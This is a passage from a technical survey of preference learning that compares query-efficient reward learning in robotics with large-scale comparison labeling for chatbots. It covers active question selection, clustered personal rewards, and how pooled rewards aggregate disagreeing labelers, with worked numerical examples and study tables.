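where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two sets of features and θ controls how quickly the correlation fades. When θ is 1, the correlation is 0.78 for behaviors that are 0.5 apart and 0.02 for behaviors that are 2 apart. If a wearer prefers one gait to another, the software therefore raises its estimates for similar gaits and hardly changes those for very different ones. It also stays uncertain about kinds of gait that the wearer has not tried.

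In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues combined Gaussian processes with questions chosen by information gain. They tested the method on a robot arm playing a version of mini-golf. Ten users each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know the targets' scores or positions. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the two features of the reward.

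With a weighted sum, the best shot is always at an extreme, such as the hardest shot as far to the right as possible. A user whose favorite target is in the middle can't teach the robot to hit it, no matter how many questions she answers.

Each user answered 15 questions for each of three methods, in mixed order, plus five random questions for testing. The robot then demonstrated the best shot according to each learned reward, and the user rated it.

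| Form of reward | How the software chose questions | Test answers predicted | Average rating of the shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | At random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The ratings are more convincing than the test results, because the gap between 74 and 62 percent is only six of the 50 test answers. Users gave the weighted sum the lowest average rating even though the software had chosen its questions carefully.

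Mini-golf is quite different from feeding someone or tidying a kitchen, and the users made up their scores for the experiment. The experiment shows that the method can learn a preference that peaks in the middle, but it does not measure how often people have such preferences about household tasks. Gaussian processes also become slow with many features, and Bıyık and colleagues note that someone still has to design the features.

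### Preparing on earlier tasks

A Gaussian process fitted to one person's answers starts from scratch with every new user. In *few-shot preference learning*, which Hejna and Sadigh proposed in 2022, researchers first train on many earlier tasks so that a new one needs only a few answers. In a simplified case where the earlier tasks have narrowed the possible rewards to 16 candidates, four answers without mistakes can identify the right one, even if each candidate is a neural network with millions of parameters. However, a new user may want something that none of the candidates represents.

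In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) use earlier tasks in this way and ask their questions while the robot is operating. In their driving simulation, each training task is a different set of preferences about lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. For each set, the software learns how much total future reward an action is likely to bring. With a new passenger, it only has to work out which set describes her best.

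The software asks a question when the answer is likely to improve what the car does. Let Q(a; w) be the future reward of action a for a passenger with preferences w. The value of a question is then

E_answer[ max_a E[Q(a; w) | answer] ] − max_a E[Q(a; w)]

The first term is the expected reward if the car hears the answer and then picks the best action. The second is the expected reward if it has to choose now. (The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum before averaging over the passenger's possible preferences. Read literally, it would give every question a value of zero, but the surrounding text describes the version shown here.)

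Suppose a slow car blocks the lane, and the passenger is equally likely to be hurried or cautious. For a hurried passenger, overtaking is worth 10 and slowing down is worth 6. For a cautious one, overtaking is worth 4 and slowing down is worth 10. Without asking, the car should slow down, which is worth 8 on average, compared with 7 for overtaking. If it asks first and gets a reliable answer, it can always choose the action worth 10, so asking adds 2 on average. The car asks when this gain exceeds a threshold set by the engineer.

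Now suppose the next lane is full, so slowing down is best for both kinds of passenger. Asking the passenger how she feels about overtaking could still reveal which kind she is, so a car that chooses questions by information gain might ask. But under Myers and colleagues' rule, the question has no value at that moment, because the car will slow down either way.

An online study with 22 people compared this rule with asking at random moments and with asking when the software was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

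| Rule for asking | Average number of questions | Average number of repeated questions | Deviation from preferred speed | "The car drove in the way I wanted" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer | 8.2 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.4 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.7 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.3 |

The uncertainty rule often led the software to ask the same question several steps in a row, because it may still be uncertain after a question and so ask again. Participants rated the new rule significantly higher than random asking on all five survey questions. They rated it significantly higher than the uncertainty rule on only one, which was whether the car asked at important moments. The survey does not clearly show that people preferred the car's driving under the new rule to its driving under the uncertainty rule.

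Before the study, participants filled in a form with their preferred lane and speed. A real car could use such a form, so questions during the drive would be more useful for preferences that are harder to state in advance, such as when to overtake. Myers and colleagues also assume that people answer immediately, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic in city traffic. A passenger can easily compare "slow down" with "move right," but comparing two small movements of a robot arm may be difficult without a picture or simulation of each.

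### A few rewards for many users

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues against learning a completely separate policy for every user. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use must go through software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A company that learns a policy for each wearer may have many more policies to validate. A single policy would be easier to validate, but it could work poorly for people with unusual preferences.

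The argument is weaker for Atalante's gait library. Engineers compute those gaits before anyone tries them, so a company could in principle validate the library once and let each wearer choose from it. Validation is harder when a neural network learns new behavior for each person.

Kim and colleagues propose a compromise called PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), in which a company learns a small number of rewards, each for a group of similar users, and trains one policy per reward. They intend it for relatively simple machines, such as exoskeletons and mobility aids, which they expect companies to sell widely before complex general-purpose robots. The website of the machine learning conference ICML has an abstract of the work, titled *Toward Deployable Personalization in Robotics*.

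In PREC, users label single clips of behavior "good" or "bad" rather than making comparisons. The software first pools the clips from all users and trains a neural network to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. Through this training, the network learns features that describe behavior. Because this step ignores the labels, labeling mistakes can't distort the features.

The company then chooses the number of groups. Each group has its own small reward network, which takes the shared features and predicts whether a user will call a clip good. The software assigns each user to the group whose network best predicts that user's labels, retrains each network on its group's labels, and repeats this for eight rounds.

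A few dozen labels can be enough to tell which group a user belongs to. Suppose one group's reward gives each of a user's 50 labels a probability of 70 percent, and another's gives each of them 60 percent. If both groups were equally likely at the start, the user is more than 2,000 times as likely to belong to the first after all 50 labels. Those labels would be far too few to reliably train a neural network for that user alone.

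If a group has only two of the 30 users, its reward could easily fit their mistakes. The software therefore also trains each group's reward on everyone else's labels, at 5 percent of their normal weight. With 50 labels per user, the two members contribute 100 labels and the 28 outsiders contribute the equivalent of 70. In a group of 15, the members contribute 750 and the outsiders only about 38. The smallest groups get the most protection from noise, but other people's preferences also influence their rewards the most.

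In the experiments, this borrowing raised the average score of the least satisfied 30 percent of users from 0.36 to 0.48 on one simulated walking robot, and by less on the other three robots. Replacing the pretrained shared features with an ordinary network lowered average satisfaction from 0.77 to 0.64 on a simulated hopping robot, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 on a running one.

The main experiments used 30 simulated users, each with different weights on three features such as stability and energy use. Each user labeled 50 or 100 clips, depending on the robot. Kim and colleagues compared PREC with a pooled reward, a separate reward for each user, and two methods from language modeling that combine everyone's data with a personal code for each user.

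With three or five groups and no labeling mistakes, PREC had the highest average satisfaction on all four robots, and the highest satisfaction among the least satisfied users. This advantage mostly held when the researchers changed 16 or 28 percent of the labels to imitate human mistakes. PREC also formed more coherent groups than methods that first estimate each user's preferences and then sort the users. That difference was negligible with two groups but large with five, even though some of the other methods had direct access to the three true features.

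These results support sharing data when each person gives few labels. They are weaker evidence that personal rewards are impractical, because the separate rewards in the comparison were neural networks trained on randomly drawn clips. Kim and colleagues did not test a personal Gaussian process with well-chosen questions, even though each mini-golf user had trained one with 15 answers. Kim and colleagues also leave tests with real people and physical robots for future work.

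## Why robotics saved questions and the laboratories bought more

Robotics researchers usually worked with about 15 to 150 answers per person, while the largest chatbot dataset had more than a million comparisons. Their different goals explain much of this gap. A company can afford many more answers about a shared chatbot because each one helps everyone who uses it, while an answer about one passenger helps only that passenger. But the two groups also used different kinds of reward for different kinds of task, which could have produced the same pattern.

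### Who shares the cost of an answer

A hypothetical car needs 60 answers from its driver, while a hypothetical chatbot with a million users needs 60,000 labels, all from people other than those users. The chatbot needs a thousand times as many answers, but only 0.06 per user. A method that halved both numbers would spare the driver 30 questions but save only 0.03 labels per chatbot user.

A company that wants twice as many labels can hire twice as many labelers, but only the driver can answer questions about her own preferences, and she has to answer them one at a time. Pooled questions can go to many people at once, as Bıyık and Sadigh noted about their own batches. If each label takes two minutes, 100 labelers can produce all 60,000 in 20 hours each.

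The company can still choose its questions. It could send out 60 batches of 1,000 questions and use the answers so far to choose each new batch, giving it as many chances to adapt as the car has with its driver. It can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models in which each labeler has their own rationality coefficient, so the value of a question depends on who answers it.

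A company can afford many labels by spreading their cost over many users, but that doesn't explain why it would buy labels it doesn't need. If each label cost a dollar, halving the 60,000 labels would save $30,000 no matter how many people used the chatbot.

The number of users matters for a different decision, which is when to stop buying labels. Suppose each doubling of the labels improves the chatbot by the same amount, much as each doubling added about the same accuracy to Stiennon and colleagues' reward models. Suppose also each improvement is worth one cent to each of the million users, or $10,000 in total. Going from 5,000 labels to 10,000 costs $5,000, so it is worth doing. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 costs $10,000 and breaks even, so the company stops around there. With ten million users, it would break even at ten times as many labels.

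Suppose that a better way of choosing questions makes each label as useful as two. Doubling the number of labels still costs the same and adds the same improvement, so the company should buy as many labels as before and get a better chatbot for the same money. Under these assumptions, buying many labels is not evidence that a laboratory didn't care about query efficiency.

### The reasons the researchers gave

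Two of the main papers, one from each side, give much the same reasons for saving questions, though one would expect different reasons if the goals had determined the methods. Bıyık and Sadigh begin with the cost of generating and labeling data and the shortage of data in robotics. Christiano and colleagues list being "economical with user feedback" as one of four requirements for their method. Neither paper bases its case for saving questions on whether users can share the cost.

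The effort that physical trials take can help explain why the exoskeleton work saved questions, but not the difference between these two lines of research. An exoskeleton wearer has to walk in each gait to compare it, so researchers have good reason to avoid wasted trials, whether the result is for one wearer or for thousands. But the driving studies showed people simulated cars, and Christiano and colleagues' robots were simulated too.

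### How many comparisons a reward needs

The form of the reward is a more serious alternative to the goals as an explanation. When a reward is a weighted sum, each answer shows which side of a boundary the person's weights lie on. A standard result in active learning covers problems of this kind, called *linear separators*, when people make no mistakes and the available questions are spread evenly over all directions. If d is the number of weights and e is the share of new comparisons that the learned weights predict wrongly, the number of well-chosen questions needed grows roughly as d log(1/e), while the number of random questions needed grows roughly as d/e.

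These expressions describe growth and leave out constants. Setting the constants to 1 and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives an idea of the pattern:

| Weights | Error | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 13 | 40 |
| 4 | 1% | 27 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3,300 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 6,600 | 100,000 |

Going from four weights to 1,000 multiplies both columns by 250. A reward with more weights therefore needs more answers, but its size alone doesn't make choosing the questions less worthwhile. The relative saving depends on the error allowed, and is threefold at 10 percent and fifteenfold at 1 percent.

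As the driving example showed, mistakes of the kind the Bradley-Terry model predicts remove the large advantage. The passenger there needed about 150 of the best possible questions to reach a standard error of 2.8 degrees. With equally large differences in features, but in random directions, she would need about 475. That ratio stays the same however small the error has to be, so choosing the questions never saves more than about two-thirds of them. (If she instead pressed the wrong button on one question in ten, no matter how easy the question was, the large advantage would survive, because asking each question a few times would settle it.)

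Labelers who compare chatbot answers disagree most when the answers are close, and this kind of noise makes choosing which questions to ask less useful. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time. With data like this, a model probably can't reach the low error rates at which choosing saves the most questions.

Choosing which questions to ask also helps less when one answer does little to predict the others. If a person has 1,000 unrelated likes and dislikes, learning them all takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers, whatever the order of the questions. Driving is nearly the opposite, because every question concerns the same few features, so an answer about speed and distance in one merge also applies to the next. Chatbot prompts are somewhere in between. A labeler's dislike of invented facts carries over from medicine to history, but how much detail she wants in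 a recipe may be unrelated to how much she wants in a legal explanation.

The savings therefore depend on the problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a guarantee on the number of labels that takes the particular problem into account. As far as the paper's authors know, this is the first such guarantee for their version of the task.

### Changing one cause at a time

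A carmaker that wanted a single reward for a million drivers, using the simple reward with two weights, would have the same financial reason as the chatbot company to buy 60,000 labels. But 150 labels already bring the error down to 2.8 degrees. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, buying 400 times as many would reduce it only to 0.14 degrees, a difference passengers would hardly notice. More labels wouldn't resolve disagreements between drivers either, because one set of weights can represent only one taste. The carmaker would sensibly stop at a dataset of the size robotics researchers collected, even though it wanted to serve everyone.

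If one person wanted her own reward model of a kind that needs 60,000 labels, she would have to work full time for about a year, at two minutes per label. Even a method that saved nine-tenths of the labels would not make this attractive. The goal therefore determines how the labels are collected, because the only practical way to train such a model is to divide the labeling among many people.

The history of the field allows a rougher comparison. Akrour and colleagues' earlier experiments and Christiano and colleagues' both aimed mainly to teach a machine a task, rather than to learn one person's taste. Akrour and colleagues could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features, and their continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues had no hand-coded features for the reward, their simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and they gathered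 about 100 times as many comparisons. The goal had changed too little to explain most of that increase. The shorter clips may explain some of it.

The neural network in the simulated robot tasks had to learn which features mattered as well as how much they mattered, which can take extra comparisons. The hidden rewards were fairly simple formulas involving distances, positions and velocities. An engineer who knew the right features could have written each reward as a weighted sum and might have needed far fewer than 700 comparisons to learn the weights. Christiano and colleagues did not try a weighted sum on the same tasks, so it is unclear how many of the 700 comparisons went toward finding the features.

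### Saving questions without a particular user

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tried to train a neural reward model with fewer comparisons, but they did not fit it to different users. In most experiments, a program answered the questions according to the task's true reward, which was hidden from the robot. With 1,400 answers, three simulated robots learned to walk or run as well as robots trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 answers, did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

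The paper attributes the improvement mainly to two changes that had little to do with choosing questions. The robot first practiced without any reward, seeking out positions and movements unlike its earlier ones, so even the first clips were worth comparing. Then, whenever the reward model changed, the software recalculated the rewards for all the robot's past experience so the robot could keep learning from it.

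Lee and colleagues also compared three ways of picking questions: at random, by disagreement among three reward models, and by how close the predicted choice was to 50–50. Both selective rules beat random choice on a four-legged robot, but neither helped on the two simpler ones. Questions near 50–50 are often hard for people, but the program that answered them never made mistakes, so this test did not account for that difficulty.

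In a smaller demonstration, the researchers answered the questions themselves and taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. They needed 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for the same task. The two backflips may not be equally good, since no common score was available to compare them. But the result shows that a neural reward model can sometimes learn from tens of answers, as long as the behavior is narrow and the person answering knows exactly what they want. So neural networks alone can't explain why chatbot training uses so many answers. The variety of things a chatbot has to do probably matters as much.

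*PEBBLE* is an imperfect test of whether goals matter. Its introduction mentions behavior tailored to "one's preference," and the paper ends with the hope that laypeople will one day teach robots, but none of its experiments compares one person's preferences with another's. The reason it gives for saving questions is that human feedback is very expensive, which applies as much to a common reward as to a personal one.

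### Choosing comparisons for language models

Since 2024, many people have tried to save labels when training a shared language model, so sharing the cost has not made query efficiency pointless. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the current model writes pairs of answers to a large random batch of prompts. Software then ranks the pairs by how useful a label would be, requests labels for the highest-ranked pairs, trains the model on them, and repeats the process. Like several later methods, the method uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

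*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports needing 33 to 68 percent fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences, although its abstract does not name the baseline. Choosing only the pairs the model was most uncertain about had produced many near-duplicates, the same problem Bıyık and Sadigh had with their batches of driving questions. The new method also favored a varied set of prompts.

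Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reported a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a language model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which answer in each possible pair a labeler would choose. The software then asked about the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The software rated "positive" against "Neutral" as the most informative pair and "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." as the least informative, where any preference would be about wording.

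With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a standard procedure that used 200,000. But the standard procedure collected all its labels on the original model's answers before training, while the new one updated the model after every 64 labels and also changed the training rule to keep performance from collapsing. The paper reports large gains from both continuous updating and choosing which pairs to label, but gives no separate figure for the labels saved by choosing. It also predicts a thousandfold saving at one million labels, based on extending fitted curves well beyond the experiments, which stopped at 200,000. According to the paper, earlier work had reported two- to fivefold gains.

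In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) more directly compared ways of choosing pairs. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 language models and chose two for another language model to judge. They used the resulting comparisons to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement on standard tests, where 1 is a perfect score. By the paper's estimate, differences smaller than 0.008 in fine-tuning and 0.02 in reward modeling could be due to chance.

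| How the software chose the pair | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the choice | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer against a small one's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs is closest to what the robotics researchers did. For fine-tuning, it was clearly worse than choosing at random, and for reward modeling, its advantage was just small enough to be due to chance. The paper's two new methods, which look for pairs with large differences in quality, did much better. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen this way gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Reward modeling needed about 40,000 to match the 60,000 random comparisons, only a third fewer.

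The large saving in fine-tuning seems to have a different source from the savings in robotics. When one answer is much better than the other, the judge's choice is easy to predict and so reveals little about what the judge wants, but the language model still gains a clear example of a good answer next to a bad one. The last row of the table shows this. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without asking anyone, and got the highest fine-tuning score. A method like this saves labels by making the judge nearly unnecessary. It would not help a robot learn whether a passenger prefers speed or distance, because only the passenger knows.

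*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) saves labels by deciding which prompts need them. An ensemble of reward models votes for the best of 20 answers to each prompt. If most of the models agree, the ensemble supplies the label. If the votes are divided, the software requests one. The software also discards pairs that the individual models rate as close to a coin flip, for much the same reason that information gain favors questions people can answer. With up to 30,000 purchased labels, the method produced better models than three alternatives with the same budget. Its lead over the closest alternative, which also chose informative pairs, was small for one of the two main models and clearer for the other.

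*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging result. It tested a method that first picks the prompts on which the language model's answers are least predictable, then picks the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in reward. Across several models and automated judges, the method produced little or no gain over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round. That ratio would be smaller with human labelers, who would add the same delay to both methods. The clearest benefit was for a two-billion-parameter model. When that model was trained on random pairs to be harmless, some runs badly damaged its general abilities, and using the chosen pairs mostly prevented this.

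Oh and colleagues suspect that modern language models learn so much before this stage that almost any varied set of comparisons is enough to steer them. This would fit OpenAI's 2019 finding that 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000 for changing the style of GPT-2's writing. But Oh and colleagues tried only one selection method, on models of up to seven billion parameters, and Melikidze and colleagues got large gains with another. It seems too early to conclude that choosing comparisons doesn't help modern models.

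Except for the 2024 work on human datasets, these results come from simulated labelers. A simulated labeler can give noisy answers, but the preferences it simulates stay the same throughout a run. Real labelers may differ in what they want, so a pair on which reward models disagree could also be one on which people disagree. Collecting more answers about that pair would measure how divided the labelers are without showing which option is better. A real team of contractors may therefore save fewer questions than these results suggest.

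### How much the goals explain

The different goals best explain why personal methods have to ask few questions. One user has limited patience, whatever kind of reward is being learned, and money can't buy more of it. The goals also explain how a laboratory could afford a million comparisons for one model.

They explain much less well why the laboratories needed so many questions. A shared reward with a few weights would not have needed that many, and a neural reward for a single narrow trick needed only 50. The laboratories needed more mostly because their reward had to learn its own features while handling prompts about almost anything. The goal also contributes, since a product for everyone has to handle more kinds of tasks than a car merging onto a highway.

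The goals also don't explain why active selection became standard in robotics but not in the laboratories. OpenAI and DeepMind tried it in 2017, with mixed results. Most of the evidence that choosing questions can save many labels for large language models appeared after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had collected the datasets described earlier. At the time, buying more labels was the more dependable way to improve a reward model. In robotics, with only four weights to learn, software can track how uncertain their values are, and choosing questions worked from the start.

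Robotics researchers probably used only a few weights partly because their goal was to learn one person's reward, and one person can't answer enough questions to train a network. But Bıyık's stated reason for keeping his rewards simple was the difficulty of the calculations, which would be just as hard if a thousand people were answering. If the form of the reward is the main obstacle, a personal reward for a chatbot should become practical once other people's comparisons have supplied the features, without any change in the goal.

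## 2023 to 2026: What a pooled reward does when people disagree

Whether a chatbot needs personal rewards depends on why people disagree about its answers. A labeler who missed an invented fact would probably change her mind after a second look, but a labeler who wants short answers won't come to agree with one who wants long ones. A pooled reward treats both kinds of disagreement as noise.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include a labeler's identity, momentary lapses, and the instructions the labeler was following.

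### Sixty percent against forty

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company that runs it asks its customers, most of them from high-income families, which answers they find more helpful. The high-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users get answers they like slightly better, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

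Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B includes it. Sixty percent of labelers value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 5. The average value is 0.6 for A and 2.0 for B, so B is better by that standard.

If everyone answers without error, 60 percent of the labels favor A. Maximum likelihood then fits a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favor of A. Each label counts once, even though the minority cares five times as much as the majority.

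Now suppose that labelers make mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Members of the majority see a gap of only 1, so they pick A 73 percent of the time. Members of the minority see a gap of 5 and pick A less than 1 percent of the time. About 44 percent of all labels then favor A, and the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.24. The labelers' preferences haven't changed, but the ranking has reversed because the majority care less and so make more mistakes.

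In this example, labelers' mistakes carry information about how strongly they feel, and that information is lost as they answer more consistently. If they all answered as if every value were about 1.6 times as large, the labels would split evenly. If they were any more consistent, A would win again. A company whose labelers want different things could therefore end up further from the answer with the higher average value by training them to be consistent, as OpenAI did.

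A better method of fitting the reward would not help in the case without errors. Suppose the minority valued B at 1 instead of 5. The average would then favor A, by 0.6 to 0.4, but every label would stay the same, so no method could distinguish the two populations by their labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank options by their average value when the differences between people are hidden.

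The average isn't obviously the right standard, though. Averaging counts one person's 5 as much as five other people's 1s, which requires a common scale that comparisons can't establish. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, since the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence.

### Ranking by Borda count

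With two options and no errors, the pooled reward follows the majority. For any number of options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks them by *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of an option is the average share of labels it wins against the other options:

BC(a) = (1 / (m − 1)) × Σ P(a preferred to b)

Here m is the number of options, the sum runs over every option b other than a, and P is the share of all labels, from all labelers, that favor a over b.

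The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and a reward function that can give any option any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly. A neural network scores all answers with the same parameters, and laboratories don't pick pairs evenly. Anthropic, for example, often showed labelers the answers that already scored highest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO, which skips the reward model, also follows Borda count.

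Another invented example, with three answers and no mistakes, shows how this differs from both majority rule and average value.

| Answer | Value to 60% of labelers | Value to 40% of labelers | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

X has the highest average value and wins 60 percent of its comparisons with Y and 60 percent of those with Z. But Y has the highest Borda count, because it wins 40 percent of its comparisons with X and all of those with Z. The fitted reward puts Y about 0.3 points ahead of X. Without the comparisons involving Z, X would have come out ahead. The ranking of two good answers can therefore depend on which bad answers the laboratory compared them with.

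Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 percent falsely marked Z above Y, Y's count would fall to 40 percent, and their favorite, X, would win. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses auction theory to design a way of collecting opinions in which honesty is each person's best strategy. Contractors have little reason to manipulate a chatbot they may never use, and comparing their ratings with one another would catch some who tried. The risk seems greater when a company trains on its own users' ratings.

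Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild further conditions, the pooled reward ranks options by average value when people's departures from the average are independent from one option to the next and follow the same distribution for each. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions, but the Pell Grant example does not, because opinions about the answer that mentions the grant vary far more than opinions about the one that leaves it out.

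As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of scores to each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but left out which criterion each labeler used. In one version of the method, the answers explained 63 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 53 percent for the harmlessness labels, and 41 percent for the two combined. The drop shows that a hidden factor affected the combined labels.

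The researchers then tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. When the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores, this fell to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. But careless labeling can also produce a wide range, and the method can't distinguish it from real disagreement between people.

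### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be for the average user. They define a training method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, users get on average half the value they could have had.

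In their analysis, each user answers by a personal Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 and a coefficient β for consistency. If each user gives only one comparison, there is a population for which every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

When β is 5, a person has a more than 99 percent chance of picking something worth 1 over something worth 0. The bound is then about 2.5, so even with unlimited users, the average user could get only 40 percent of the achievable value. The bound rises with β for the same reason that careful labelers made things worse in the Pell Grant example.

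For large β, the worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice this bound. When training limits how far the model may drift from its starting point, as it usually does, the worst case can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues find that *Nash learning from human feedback* essentially reaches the bound even with such a limit. This method looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote.

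These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show that any existing chatbot loses this much. They also depend on each person contributing few answers. If one person answered the same questions many times, the software could recover that person's values, up to a constant, from the pattern of mistakes. That requires a dataset that has many answers from each person and records who gave each one.

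### How much of the disagreement is real?

People also change their own judgments over time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They did so 74 percent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

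Two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency would also agree about 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than OpenAI's labelers did on their own tasks. To show that people's tastes really differ, a study would have to find that people agree with themselves more often than with others.

The PRISM dataset was an early attempt to record individual preferences on a large scale. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. They then chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to raise values and controversies in some conversations. They rated the answers by their own standards, whereas most contractors follow guidelines for what makes an answer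 good.

In the opening survey, participants rated the importance of several model qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People seem to agree that they want accurate answers but disagree about how much a model should reflect their values.

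Model ratings also depended on who gave them. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people also varied a lot, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for the single model that would please the most people in their US sample. A participant shown that model's answer next to answers from three random others would choose it only 45 percent of the time. They conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it. Participants wrote different prompts, and the best model overall can give a poor answer to a particular prompt. Random choice would pick it 25 percent of the time, and people's favorites are not entirely stable. When some participants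 returned for a later experiment, the model they rated highest in a conversation was the one they ranked first only 69 percent of the time.

That later experiment offers better evidence that preferences last. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 of the original participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI model should behave. Ninety-two percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47 percent edited it. It is easier to agree with one's own statement than to make the same choice twice, and many participants had asked for things nearly everyone wants. Still, these preferences look much steadier than the choices between individual answers.

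### When the answers are too similar

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in values more directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper from Meta. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, with four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared three of the answers so that two were at opposite ends of a scale of values and one was in between. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from concern with security to concern with self-expression.

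In every country, people's choices were spread widely across both scales, with the largest number near the middle. Some of this spread must be chance, since each person's position on a scale rests on only about seven answers. The survey also offered people answers that differed from each other more than usual, so it shows that people can disagree but is weaker evidence of how often they disagree over ordinary chatbot output.

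When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression. By the paper's measure, these answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. In sets of four answers sampled in the usual way from one model, only 15 percent on average included a traditional answer. A religious labeler who has to choose among four secular replies to a message about grief can't show that she wanted a religious one. The driving studies had a similar problem when their hand-made features could not express a preference that one careful driver had and another didn't.

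To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a labeler that always preferred one kind of value. Chatbots trained on its choices between PRISM's original answers hardly moved toward that value, even though 21 different models had written the answers. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. Chatbots fine-tuned on choices among these beat the original model on the chosen value about 70 to 90 percent of the time. More labels on similar answers would not have had this effect.

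The researchers used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset much larger than PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts given to at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

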